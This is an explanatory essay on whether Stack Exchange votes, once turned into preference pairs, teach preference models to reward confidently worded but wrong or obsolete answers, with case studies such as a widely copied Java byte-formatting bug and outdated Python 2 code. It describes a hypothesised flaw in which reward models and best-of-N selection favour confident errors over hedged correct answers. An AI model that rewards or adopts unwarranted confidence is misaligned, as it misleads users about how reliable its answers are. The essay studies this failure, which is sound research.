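# Confidently wrong accepted answers on Q&A sites, and whether preference models learn to reward them

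## How votes on answers become training labels

A Q&A site is a website where people post questions, other people answer them, and readers vote on the answers. The best-known example is Stack Overflow, a programming site that opened in 2008 and became the first member of Stack Exchange, a network of more than a hundred Q&A sites on subjects from mathematics to cooking. Users of these sites have cast many millions of votes, and developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have used those votes to train *preference models*. A preference model takes a question and an answer and outputs a score, and it is trained to give higher scores to answers with more votes. Those scores can then guide the training of another model that writes answers.

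Some popular answers are wrong because they contain bugs, security holes or outdated advice, and many of them express no doubt. If voters favour these answers because the writer sounds sure, a preference model trained on the votes might learn to reward confident wording, and chatbots trained with that model might learn to use it. Whether this happens depends partly on what a vote measures, which depends on how these sites work.

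### Asking, voting and accepting

Anyone can answer a question, and readers with enough standing on the site can vote each answer up or down. An answer's *net votes*, displayed as its score, are its upvotes minus its downvotes. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed about five million posts and 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities, up to September 2014. Questions received almost three answers on average, though 42% received only one and about 10% received none. Half of the first answers arrived within three hours.

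A user's standing is measured by *reputation*, a public points total that grows mainly when other users upvote their posts. Newcomers need about 15 points before they can vote. According to *alternate sorting orders* (2009), a post on Stack Overflow's company blog, each user at that time had 30 votes a day and lost reputation for casting a downvote. A reader who spotted a mistake therefore lost a little reputation by downvoting the answer, but upvoting had no such penalty.

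The asker alone can mark one answer as accepted. According to Stack Overflow's help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the mark means only that the answer worked for the asker personally. The answer's writer gains 15 reputation points and the asker gains 2. Some askers never return to accept an answer, and others don't move the mark when a better answer arrives. On the technical sites that Burghardt and colleagues studied, askers accepted an answer to 59% of questions.

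Authors and other users can edit an answer long after it was posted. The answer keeps the votes it already had, so part of its score may reflect an earlier version.

By default, the site lists answers by net votes, highest first. For years it also pinned the accepted answer to the top, whatever its score. In September 2021, staff announced on Meta Stack Exchange, the forum for discussing the network, that Stack Overflow had dropped the pin. Other sites kept it unless their users asked for its removal. The Math and Physics communities asked, while Super User, a site about computer use, chose to keep the pin. Stack Overflow (2026) has since begun beta testing a redesigned site, but the training sets discussed here were complete before then.

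### Correct, accepted, highly voted, confidently worded

An answer can be correct, accepted, highly voted or confidently worded, and it can have any of these properties without the others. It is correct if it solves the problem as asked, which for code usually means that it runs and does the right thing on every input that matters. It is accepted if the asker marked it as having solved the problem. It is highly voted if its upvotes exceed its downvotes by a wide margin. It is confidently worded if the writer states it without hedges such as "I think" or "I haven't tested this on an empty list".

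A *confident error* is an answer that is wrong for the question asked and is stated without hedging. The term describes only the text, since the writer may have been unsure and simply written briefly. An *obsolete answer* does not work, or is no longer advisable, with current software or knowledge, whether or not it was once right. If it was, it may have deserved all its votes.

Acceptance "just means that it worked for the person who asked", according to the site's About page as quoted by a user on Meta Stack Exchange, so an accepted answer isn't necessarily the best one. Burghardt and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's vote score and its acceptance.

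Users disagree about whether the asker's acceptance or the vote count deserves more trust. In a Meta Stack Exchange debate over pinning accepted answers, one user argued that the asker has the problem and so has a reason to try the solution, whereas other people upvote an answer that "just looks convincing". The same user had seen answers that did not work get many upvotes, and had seen some accepted too. Another user considered the asker the least qualified person to choose. Both have a point, because an asker can run the code and still miss a bug that appears only on rare inputs, and an expert who would recognise the bug may vote without running anything.

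Burghardt and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict which answer a user would vote for or accept. The two strongest predictors were the answer's position on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question. The writer's reputation, the number of links and the ease of reading were weak predictors. Askers relied on position and relative length even more than voters did. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, especially when the question had many answers. These results don't prove that voters choose badly, since a long answer near the top may well be the best one. The researchers did not measure correctness or confident wording.

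A change to the site allowed a cleaner test of the effect of position. Until August 2009, answers with equal scores appeared oldest first; after that they appeared in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, compared votes on tied answers before and after the change. They found that the older answer was up to 30% more likely to win a vote when it came first than when the order was random. With fifteen answers on the page, its probability of winning the vote rose from about 0.35 to about 0.45. The researchers also paid online workers to pick the best answer to questions about English, and showed some of them made-up scores. When eight answers were ranked by these scores, workers picked one from the top half 68% of the time. But when there were only two answers and no scores, workers tended to pick the second.

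A writer's reputation also affects votes. Good writers tend to have high reputations, so a correlation between reputation and votes can't separate the effect of reputation from that of answer quality. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) addresses this with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. The instrument is the popularity of the questions a writer answered in the past. Answering popular questions earns a writer more points and badges but does not make the writer's next answer better. On three Stack Exchange sites, gold badges, which are rare awards shown beside the writer's name, raised votes strongly. Silver badges had a moderate effect, and bronze badges and total points had small ones. These estimates depend on the assumption that past popularity affects votes only through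 reputation, which no data can confirm.

### From votes to scores

Developers first turn the votes into *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to one question and a label that marks one of them as better. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange by randomly picking two answers to a question with different net votes and labelling the one with more as better. The label may not reflect anyone's comparison of the two answers. Many voters may have seen only one of them, and one may have been on the page for years longer than the other.

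Such pairs are attractive because they cost almost nothing. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced *preference model pre-training*, in which a preference model trains on a large public set of votes before a smaller set of judgements made specifically for training. They used their own method to score Stack Exchange answers. To build a preference model, engineers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score *r*.

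The link between scores and pairs is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The lead is the *log-odds* of winning, or the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula with a different unit, and a lead of 100 Elo points means a win rate of 64%.

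Training starts from scores that are close to arbitrary and adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the model does badly. For one pair the loss is

−log P(better beats worse) = log(1 + e^(r_worse − r_better)).

If the model scores the better answer 1 point higher than the worse one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the worse answer 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore change it most.

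Suppose the training data contain many pairs that compare an answer of type A with one of type B, and the labels mark A as better in a fraction q of them. If P is the model's probability that A wins, the average loss is −q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P), which is smallest when P = q. Training therefore moves the model's probability towards the rate at which voters preferred A, whatever their reasons were.

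Developers use the finished scores in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a language model to produce answers that the preference model, here called a *reward model*, scores highly. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the language model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A penalty keeps the language model from becoming too different from its starting version. In *best-of-N*, the language model generates N answers without further training, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

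### Random and systematic label errors

Some labels will be wrong because the worse answer got more votes. The harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones are.

*Random label error* consists of wrong labels that occur by chance, regardless of any feature of the answers. Suppose that voters would prefer the correct answer over a wrong one 73% of the time, a true lead of 1, and that 20% of the labels are then flipped at random. The correct answer now wins in 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 of the pairs, or about 64%, and a model that fits these labels gives it a lead of about 0.57 instead of 1. In general, if a share e of the labels flips, the margin over one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the correct answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. With a fifth of the labels flipped, it takes about three times as many pairs to establish which answer is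 ahead with the same certainty, which is manageable for anyone with millions of free pairs.

*Systematic label error* consists of wrong labels that go with a feature of the answers, such as age, length or confident wording. Suppose that voters, in effect, add 1 to an answer's log-odds if it is correct and 1.5 if it is confidently worded. These weights are invented for the sake of the arithmetic. A correct but hedged answer then has a total of 1, and a confident error has 1.5. The correct answer is behind by 0.5 and wins only 38% of the time. The other pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one look much healthier:

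| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Lead of the correct answer | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| confident | hedged | 2.5 | 92% |
| confident | confident | 1 | 73% |
| hedged | hedged | 1 | 73% |
| hedged | confident | −0.5 | 38% |

A preference model that fits these votes well ranks the confident error above the hedged correct answer. More votes of the same kind would only bring its predicted win rate for the correct answer closer to 38%. This fault is easy to miss because, if the four pairings are equally common, the correct answer wins 69% of the time overall. Someone who checked only that figure would conclude that the votes track correctness fairly well.

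Voters have some reason to favor confident answers. People who know a subject often write about it more firmly than people who are guessing, and a reader who cannot test an answer has to judge it some other way. But voters can choose badly if they give confidence too much weight, or if confidence is a poor guide to correctness, as it may be on hard questions where the honest answer contains a "probably". Votes also don't reward *calibration*, the agreement between how much confidence an answer expresses and how often such answers are right, because calibration shows up only across many answers and voters judge them one question at a time.

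A preference model can learn a bias that researchers have measured in voters only if the bias is linked to something in the text of the question or answer. The model's input doesn't include the gold badge beside the writer's name or the answer's position on the page when people voted. Votes that went to an answer because of its badge or position therefore act much like random error, unless badge holders write in a recognisable style or certain kinds of answers tend to reach the top. The second exception is plausible. If a few early voters favour the firmer of two answers, it moves up the page, and later voters who favour whatever comes first will widen its lead. A model can pick up length and confident wording directly from the text, and often age too, from version numbers and the names of old software libraries.

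Using the scores to select answers can then magnify a small preference. Take the invented weights again, and a language model that gives a hedged correct answer to some question nine times in ten and a confident error once in ten. Left alone, it is wrong 10% of the time. With best-of-N and N = 16, the system outputs the confident error whenever at least one turns up among the sixteen answers, which happens 81% of the time. (If the language model sometimes produced an answer that was both confident and correct, that one would win, so the damage falls mainly on questions where it has no such answer to give.)

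### The claim as four links

The claim that preference models learn from Q&A votes to reward confident error is really a chain of four claims:

1. Wrong answers win votes, often enough to matter.
2. They win partly because of how they read or when they were posted, and not just by chance.
3. A preference model trained on the votes learns this.
4. Training another model against the preference model's scores strengthens it.

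Each link can fail even if the others hold. If wrong answers win votes only by luck, the error is random, and the arithmetic above suggests that a large training set will mostly make up for it. Even if voters do favor firm prose, a capable enough model might learn that correctness explains more of the votes and give wording little weight. A bias learned from votes might also fade in the second stage of training, which replaces them with better judgements. And the penalty in RLHF might keep the language model close enough to its starting point that a mild bias in the scores has only a mild effect on its answers.

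The voting studies mostly concern the second link, and cover only part of it. They show that an answer's position on the page and its writer's badges win it votes that its content did not earn, but they do not show that confident wording has the same effect. The following cases test the links, starting with a short piece of Java code that thousands of programmers copied.

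## A widely copied Java answer with a bug, and how voters judge answers

In 2010 a Stack Overflow user asked how to show a number of bytes in a readable form in Java, so that 1024 would become "1 Kb" and 1024 × 1024 would become "1 Mb". Someone had already answered with a loop that tried each unit, from largest to smallest, until one fitted. Lundblad (2019), in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!*, recalls thinking logarithms would do the job more neatly and posting an answer that used them. That answer collected over a thousand upvotes, and nine years later Lundblad published an account of its bug.

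### How the code goes wrong

The code can count in units of 1000 or of 1024. With units of 1000, it works like this:

1. If there are fewer than 1000 bytes, print the number followed by "B".
2. Otherwise, divide log(bytes) by log(1000) and drop everything after the decimal point. Call the result *exp*.
3. Pick a letter from the list k, M, G, T, P, E: the first if *exp* is 1, the second if it is 2, and so on.
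4. Divide the number of bytes by 1000 to the power *exp*, round to one decimal place, and print the result with the letter and "B".

For 123,456,789 bytes, the division in step 2 gives about 2.70, so *exp* is 2 and the letter is M. Step 4 gives 123.456789, which rounds to 123.5, and the code correctly prints "123.5 MB".

For 999,999 bytes, the division in step 2 gives about 1.99999986. Dropping the decimals leaves 1, so the letter is k. In step 4, 999,999 divided by 1000 is 999.999, which rounds to 1000.0. The code prints "1000.0 kB" when it should print "1.0 MB". This happens because step 2 chooses the unit before step 4 rounds the number, and rounding can raise the number to 1000, where the unit should change.

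| Bytes | *exp* | Before rounding | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999,949 | 1 | 999.949 | 999.9 kB | 999.9 kB |
| 999,950 | 1 | 999.95 | 1000.0 kB | 1.0 MB |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999.999 | 1000.0 kB | 1.0 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 MB | 1.0 MB |

Only 50 of the 999,000 whole numbers from 1,000 to 999,999 trigger the bug, or about one in 20,000. Someone who tested the code on a thousand sizes picked at random from that range would have about a 5% chance of hitting one.

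Lundblad's repair moves to the next unit as soon as the rounded number would reach 1000. But for 999,949,999,999,999,999 bytes, the repaired code printed "1000.0 PB" instead of "999.9 PB", because the type of number Java uses for such calculations can't hold that many digits exactly. Negative inputs also came out wrong. Lundblad fixed these faults too, but the resulting code was so hard to read that he would not use it in production software.

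### Copies without links

Lundblad's title refers to a study of whether programmers credit the code they take from Stack Overflow, as its licence requires. In *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, Baltes and Diehl (2018) searched the Java files on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for links to Stack Overflow answers. Lundblad's answer was linked most often, in 21 distinct lines of code. The researchers then searched for the code itself, using a pattern that allowed for small changes, and found it in 997 files. After they excluded identical files, 448 remained, of which only 97 contained a link to the answer or its question.

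"Most copied" is a slight exaggeration, since the ranking counted links rather than copies. The second answer on the list, which reads a stream of data into text, appeared in 913 distinct files. But Lundblad's code was certainly copied, including into OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java. Its maintainers removed the code because of a licence problem after Baltes asked where it came from.

Copying spreads a bug and makes it harder to correct. If a copied method has no link to the original answer, whoever maintains it can't easily check whether someone has since posted a fix. In a survey by Baltes and Diehl, 49% of 122 programmers said that the last time they copied or adapted code from the site, they had not noted the source.

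### Why votes and acceptance missed it

An asker who tried the two examples from the question would have seen nothing wrong. In the 1024 mode, the code turns 1024 into "1.0 KiB" and 1,048,576 into "1.0 MiB", where the "i" marks units based on 1024. The answer worked on those inputs, and acceptance means only that an answer worked for the asker.

To find the bug, voters would have had to think about rounding at the boundary between two units, or run the code on one of the few sizes that trigger it. Even someone who saw "1000.0 kB" might not have thought it worth reporting, because it is still readable and very nearly correct.

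Voters also could not have picked a correct answer, because according to Lundblad all 22 answers the question had by 2019 contained this bug or a variant of it. The older loop has it too. Because 999,999 is less than a million, the loop chooses kB and then rounds the value up to 1000.0. A preference model therefore could not learn to handle 999,999 correctly from pairs of these answers, however careful the voters were. Every label could correctly identify the better answer overall, so this problem is distinct from both random and systematic label error.

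The answer counts as a confident error only if 999,999 is an input that matters. If it is, the error is a confident one because code contains no hedges unless the programmer writes them in a comment. The case would then support the claim that wrong answers can win many votes, but not the claim that they win because of how they read, since the competing answers were wrong too.

### Wrong answers that somebody noticed

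On the discussion board of Stack Exchange's personal finance site, one user described making a worse mistake. They had written what they called a "good, convincing" answer to a question about health savings accounts, which are American accounts with tax advantages for paying medical bills. It was the only answer, other people upvoted it, and the asker accepted it. Six months later, after more reading, the user decided it was completely wrong, rewrote it to argue the opposite and told the asker.

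This is close to a pure confident error, but it could have done little damage to a preference model because a question with only one answer produces no preference pairs. If there had been a second answer, the date of the data would have mattered, because the votes that the wrong version earned now count in favour of the corrected one.

The same user mentioned another question where they and a second person gave conflicting answers, each citing sources. The user's answer got more votes, but they could not say which was correct. Programmers can at least test an answer by running the code, but a reader with a tax question often has no such test, and two lawyers may read the same law differently.

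In a 2012 discussion on Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, a user complained about the answers to a question on how to make a Windows script pause for a few seconds. The user called the accepted and most upvoted answer wrong and misleading, and the runner-up a horrible workaround. A moderator replied that both answers worked but were poor solutions. Another user pointed out that administrators had relied on the workaround for years before Windows included a proper command for it. So some of the answers called wrong in such complaints are only inelegant or outdated.

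The same discussion included a clearer example, an accepted answer about how one server address can serve several secure websites. It had 36 upvotes and 2 downvotes. One critic showed that the answer gave the wrong mechanism, a way of switching to encryption partway through a connection that browsers don't support. The browser actually includes the site's name in its opening message. Commenters had pointed this out, and the author had added a correct link but left most of the mistaken explanation in place.

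The critic had also followed another wrong answer for years, this one to a question from September 2009. The critic downvoted it and commented on it in September 2010, then added a more detailed comment in December 2011, but people kept upvoting it. It lost its lead in March 2012, only after the critic had posted a long answer with references. The critic suspected that some people upvote whatever already has the highest score.

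Voters sometimes catch mistakes. Participants also pointed to an accepted answer with about ten more downvotes than upvotes, where voters clearly disagreed with the asker's choice. All these stories come from people who went looking for errors, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

### Do votes predict reliable code?

The best evidence here on how often posted code is faulty concerns one kind of fault, the misuse of APIs. An API is the set of ready-made operations that a software library offers programmers, and many of these operations work safely only under certain conditions. For instance, a program that opens a file should close it afterwards, and one that takes the next item from a list should first check that there is one. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) built a tool called ExampleCheck to find code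 that breaks such rules, and ran it on 217,818 Stack Overflow posts.

It flagged 31% of them for potential misuse that might crash a program or leave it holding memory or files it no longer needs. The faults were of three types: missing control structures (such as code to handle a failure), missing or misordered operations, and incorrect checks before an operation. Accepted and upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable than the others.

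That result concerns only potential misuse. *Analyzing and Supporting Adaptation of Online Code Examples* (2019) explains that the tool compared the posts with common patterns of use in code on GitHub. An unusual but harmless snippet may therefore fail the test. Writers also leave out routine checks to keep an example short, and readers may expect to add them. *Mining API Usage Scenarios from Stack Overflow* (2021) reports that users upvote examples with small syntax errors, such as a missing semicolon, because they still find them useful. Voters may likewise know that an example is incomplete and upvote it anyway.

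The 31% figure also leaves out many faults. Lundblad's code would presumably not be flagged, because it uses Java's logarithm and formatting operations properly and its error is in the arithmetic between them. So the figure is not an estimate of how many answers are wrong, but it does suggest that faults are common enough to appear in a large share of preference pairs. If each answer had a 31% chance of a flagged fault, independently of the other, 43% of pairs would contain one flagged answer and one unflagged answer, and another 10% would contain two flagged answers.

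What a preference model would learn from the mixed pairs depends on the votes. If votes are unrelated to misuse, the clean answer wins about half the time, and a model that fits the labels learns no preference for either careful or careless code. Failing to prefer careful code is a real weakness, but for the model to reward the fault, the flagged answers would have to win more often than the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report that in their summary of the results.

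### What voters go by

As the previous section described, an answer's place on the page and its share of the words were the strongest predictors of votes in the statistical model of Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues. The published version of that work examines how this changes as the number of answers grows. Burghardt and colleagues fitted their model to votes from August 2009 to the end of 2013, then tried to predict votes in 2014, for questions with two to twenty answers.

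They measured how well the model distinguished the answers users chose from those they passed over, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The score approached or exceeded 0.9 as the number of answers grew. With enough answers on the page, a model given only their order did about as well as the full model.

The order of posting had little effect on votes, which counts against one possible explanation, that later answers improve on earlier ones and so draw the votes. Two other explanations fit the data. People who vote late, when many answers have already arrived, might be less careful, or people might read less closely when there is more to read, which the researchers call *cognitive load*. Taking up a large share of the page helped an answer, but a higher word count in itself went with slightly fewer votes. That looks more like an effect of visibility than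 a preference for thorough answers.

Good answers may simply rise to the top, so the 2009 change in the order of tied answers is the cleaner test of whether position affects votes. An earlier analysis of that change, by Oktay, Taylor and Jensen, pooled all the votes and found no significant effect of position. Burghardt and colleagues separated the votes by the number of answers on the page and found an effect that grew with that number.

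In their experiment with 498 paid workers, 228 saw the made-up scores and 270 saw none. Once the researchers controlled for each answer's position in the list, its displayed score had no significant relation to whether workers picked it. But showing scores made workers favour the top of the list more, and they moved the mouse over the lower answers 5% less.

With two answers on the page, the workers chose the top one about as often as real voters did on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites, even though the workers' lists were in random order and the real lists presumably had the better answer on top more often than not. The researchers take this as a sign that position matters more than quality for most questions. That may be too strong, because two groups can reach similar percentages for different reasons. With eight answers, real voters favoured the top one more than the workers did, so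 quality may have had some influence. The workers also agreed with each other fairly well. Averaged over positions, answers popular in a list of two tended to be popular in a list of eight, with rank correlations of 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them.

### Early votes

The Server Fault critic's suspicion that votes attract votes is hard to check, because a good answer will collect votes early and late anyway. Dev and colleagues addressed this problem with instrumental variables, as they did for badges. Their instruments here were the time between question and answer and the order in which answers arrived, and they adjusted for the writer's reputation.

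Both early votes and early position raised later votes on all three sites studied. A simple regression overstated the effect of early votes about twofold on each site. On the site about English, it put the effect at 0.80, while the causal estimate was 0.44, with early votes defined as the first 5% of votes on a question's answers. The regression understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. Position had about twice as much influence on Super User as on the mathematics site.

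These estimates assume that fast and slow answers do not otherwise differ in ways voters care about, which is doubtful. Experienced users tend to answer first, and the researchers admit that reputation is only a rough measure of expertise. A quick answer may also be shorter, less tested or more firmly worded. If so, the text accounts for part of the apparent effect of early votes.

The results also don't fit well with those of the paid workers, who showed no sign of following the scores themselves. The settings differ, since the workers were paid to pick one answer and the site's users were free to vote or not. In both studies, scores and positions largely moved together, so their effects are hard to separate. An early lead seems to help, but it is less clear whether this is because people trust the score or because they read from the top.

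Programmers call the advantage of a quick reply the "Fastest Gun in the West" problem. The advantage isn't always decisive, and Lundblad posted his answer despite it because he thought the existing one left room for another.

If an early lead lasts, it can affect the training labels. Labels like those Wang and colleagues used record only which answer is ahead, so they ignore the size of the lead. But they don't correct for a few early voters having decided which answer was ahead, perhaps because they liked its style.

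### Does hedging cost votes?

The outcome therefore depends on what early voters like, and these studies do not show whether they like confidence. Burghardt and colleagues' model included twelve features of an answer, such as its readability and number of links, but no measure of hedging. Dev and colleagues used variables describing the question, the writer, the timing and the votes, but none describing the answer's wording. The evidence here does not test this part of the second link on Q&A sites, though readers' judgements of chatbot answers are indirect evidence about it.

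To test whether voters reward confidence itself, researchers would have to hold correctness fixed. Hedged answers are probably wrong more often, so answers with phrases like "I think" could earn fewer votes even if voters cared only about correctness. Researchers could take answers they know to be right or wrong, write a firm and a hedged version of each, and show each reader one version at random. A rougher test would check whether an answer gains votes faster after its writer deletes "I haven't tested this" and leaves the code alone. Edits also draw new attention to a question, so researchers would need to compare these answers with similar ones that were edited in some other way.

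Such a test might not show a penalty for hedging. An experienced programmer may value a warning that the code fails on an empty list, and trust the writer more for including it. The previous section used an invented weight for confident wording. These voting studies don't provide the real value, which could be zero or negative.

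## Obsolete answers that keep their votes

Lundblad's code contained its bug from the day he posted it. Other answers are correct when people vote for them and become wrong later, because a new version of a language or library works differently. The votes stay, so an answer that is now wrong can still appear at the top of the page and count as the preferred answer in a preference pair.

### Finding obsolete answers through comments

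Stack Overflow has no official mark for an obsolete answer, but readers often complain in the comments below one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) used those complaints to find such answers in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*. They searched an August 2017 copy of the site's data for comments containing "deprecated" (still working, but no longer recommended by its makers), "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They dropped an answer if the same word appeared in the question or in any of the replies, since the whole discussion might then concern old software. That left 52,177 answers.

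Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 669 answers by hand, using software documentation and other online sources. Of these, 167 (25%) were not obsolete. Some commenters had used the word about something else, and others were only asking whether the answer was out of date or predicting that it soon would be. The researchers then kept sampling until they had 669 obsolete answers.

They sorted these into *legacy* and *invalid* answers. A legacy answer still works for some people, but experts would no longer recommend it in general. One example applied only to older versions of Rails, a toolkit for building websites. An invalid answer no longer works at all, or relies on a standard that a newer one has replaced. Legacy answers made up 63.8% of the sample, so the researchers advised the site against simply deleting obsolete answers.

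Changes in outside libraries accounted for 31.7% of the cases and changes in programming languages for 30.9%. Dead links and other outdated references accounted for 15.5%, and outdated tools for 12.9%.

Askers tag each question by subject, so the researchers could compare subjects. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, had the highest rate, with complaints about 0.36% of its answers. Ajax, a technique for updating a web page without reloading it, was second at 0.34%. Android and Objective-C, a language long used for iPhone apps, both had 0.32%. The ranking is plausible because web and mobile software changes quickly, but it also depends on how readily programmers in each field complain.

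### Obsolete on the first day

For 58.4% of the answers, the complaint came within 24 hours of posting. Software rarely changes that fast, so the researchers concluded that more than half of the answers were probably already obsolete when posted. One answer recommended a component of Microsoft's .NET system, and three minutes later a commenter pointed out that the component was obsolete and named its replacement.

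That percentage comes from the full set of 52,177, including the false alarms. If a quarter of the set are false alarms, the true share ranges from about 45%, if all of those comments came on the first day, to about 78%, if none did.

A bigger problem is that people comment most when an answer is new, because the asker and rival answerers are still reading. An answer that goes out of date four years later gets a comment only if a visitor notices and bothers to write one. So the result covers only obsolete answers that somebody complained about, and the share of first-day cases among all obsolete answers could be much lower. Many of the first-day cases may also have been legacy answers, which recommended an old method that still worked.

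### After somebody noticed

In the hand-checked sample, users updated the obsolete answer in only 20.5% of cases and added a new answer to deal with the problem in 6.3%. When they did react, they took 118 days on average. Accepted answers made up 44.1% of the full set, but the researchers found no asker who had moved the acceptance mark after a complaint.

People who had taken no earlier part in the discussion pointed out the problem in 38.2% of cases, compared with 24.3% for answerers and 20.5% for askers. In 44.8% of cases a comment supplied an up-to-date solution. A careful reader could find that comment, but it would be missing from the input of a preference model that receives only the question and the answers.

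The 20.5% is probably too low because the study excluded answers that contained the search word. If an author responded to a complaint by adding "this method is now deprecated", the answer would have dropped out of the sample. Authors also describe themselves as more diligent. Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Oliveto (2017), in *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code*, surveyed 201 users with high reputations. Of the 131 who had been told about outdated code in their answers, more than half said they frequently fixed it, and 26 said they rarely or never did. However, people may exaggerate their good habits, and these users were unusually active.

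Zhang and colleagues also looked for obsolete answers without relying on complaints. RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards, and a newer one often replaces an older one. Of 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC, 10,793 cited one that had since been replaced, and users had updated only 611 of those answers (5.7%). Some of these old citations will be harmless, because a new standard can keep the rule that the answer relied on.

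These figures don't give the overall rate of obsolete answers. The site had about 23 million answers at the time, so the 52,177 that the search found make up roughly 0.2%. That is close to a minimum, because the search missed obsolete answers that drew no comment or whose comments used other words, such as "this doesn't work any more". Finding the real rate would require testing a random sample of all answers.

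### Python code that stopped working

A computer can do part of that testing for Python code. Python 3, released in 2008, deliberately broke compatibility with Python 2, and official support for Python 2 ended on 1 January 2020. The line `print "hello"` works in Python 2 but is an error in Python 3, which requires brackets around the text.

In *Unveiling Python Version Compatibility Challenges in Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, Yang, Kanda and colleagues (2024) took the highest-scored answer to each Python question in a March 2020 copy of Stack Overflow, provided its score was positive. These 976,807 answers contained about 1.38 million code snippets. Without running the code, the researchers checked whether each snippet was valid syntax in Python 2.7 and in each version from 3.5 to 3.8.

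| Result | Share of code snippets |
|---|---|
| All five versions accepted it | 54.9% |
| No version accepted it | 32.0% |
| Only Python 2.7 accepted it | 5.3% |
| Only Python 3 accepted it (some or all versions) | 3.5% |
| Python 2.7 and some, but not all, versions of Python 3 accepted it | 4.3% |

The last three rows add up to the researchers' main figure of 13.1% of snippets with version problems. But that figure includes code that works only in Python 3, which isn't obsolete. The clearest obsolete group is the 5.3% that worked only in Python 2.7, which is about 8% of the snippets that worked in at least one version.

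Even that misses code that both versions accept but treat differently, such as 3/2, which gives 1 in Python 2 and 1.5 in Python 3. The 32% that every version rejected may also include some obsolete code, along with incomplete fragments and text that isn't Python.

Only 16% of the Python 2-only snippets had a correct version label, either in the question's tags or in the answer, so readers seldom had a warning. All of these snippets came from top-scored answers, so the study shows that obsolete code can get the most votes, but not how often a better, current answer was further down the page.

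### Copies that miss later repairs

Code that a user copies from a software project into an answer doesn't update when the project's programmers improve the original. In *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018) compared 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers with the code of 111 open-source projects. They checked 2,289 similar pairs by hand and found strong evidence that users had copied 153 of the snippets from a particular project. Of these, 100 were outdated, including 10 with bugs.

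"Outdated" means that the original has since changed, so the 66% is not a failure rate. The buggy copies are about 7% of the 153. The sample is also narrow, because it includes only snippets of at least ten lines.

One of their examples does the same job as Lundblad's code. In April 2009 a user answered a question about readable file sizes with code from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. In February 2013 Hadoop's programmers rewrote that code because it had a race condition, a fault in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. In October 2017 the old version was still in the answer, and the page had 2,886 views. (It also has a boundary bug like Lundblad's: 1,048,575 bytes comes out as 1024 k instead of 1 m.)

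In another example, a user answered a question in March 2014 by copying a Hadoop method that compares two records. That November, Hadoop's programmers added one line to make the method release memory it no longer needed. Three years later, the accepted answer still lacked that line.

### How an old answer stays ahead

Greg Wilson, a programmer, wrote in his review of *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* that finding an answer was easy, but finding an up-to-date one was not (Wilson, 2022).

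Net votes are a running total, and old votes count as much as new ones. Votes lock after a few minutes unless someone edits the answer, so a user who upvoted in 2012 and has since changed their mind usually cannot take it back. New downvotes can offset old upvotes, but Stack Overflow's staff wrote in March 2022 that too few readers cast them on older or popular posts. On answers with positive scores, about a fifth of upvotes came on the first day, and most came after the answer was two years old.

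Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old answer has 400 net votes and gains 20 a year, while a new, better answer gains 70 a year. The gap closes by 50 votes a year, so the better answer needs eight years to catch up. Until then, a preference pair built from their net votes marks the old answer as better. The wait may be longer because the new answer starts at the bottom of the page, where it may gain fewer than 70 votes a year.

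The staff's figures give a rough idea of how often this matters. They calculated how answers would rank if a vote lost half its value each year and counted for nothing after five years. The top answer would change on 7.5% of questions with more than one answer and some recent voting, or about 182,000 questions. The new top answers were on average 341 days newer than the old ones. Under three other formulas that reduced old votes faster, the highest share of questions with a new top answer was 13.2%.

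Recent votes and lifetime votes usually agree on the best answer, perhaps because most answers stay correct. But recent voters also saw the existing order and scores, and the studies of answer position suggest that this influenced them, so the agreement is weak evidence that the leading answer is still right.

### Right once, or never right

The answer with more votes in a preference pair can be the worse one because it has become outdated or because voters misjudged it. For example, a Python 2 answer from 2010 might have 300 votes while a Python 3 answer from 2018 has 40. The 300 voters were right when they voted. In another pair, both answers might date from the same week in 2018, and the one with 300 votes never worked properly.

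In both cases the preference model receives only the texts and a label that marks the wrong answer as better. To tell the cases apart, someone would need the dates of each answer, each vote and the software change, which pairs built from net votes alone don't include.

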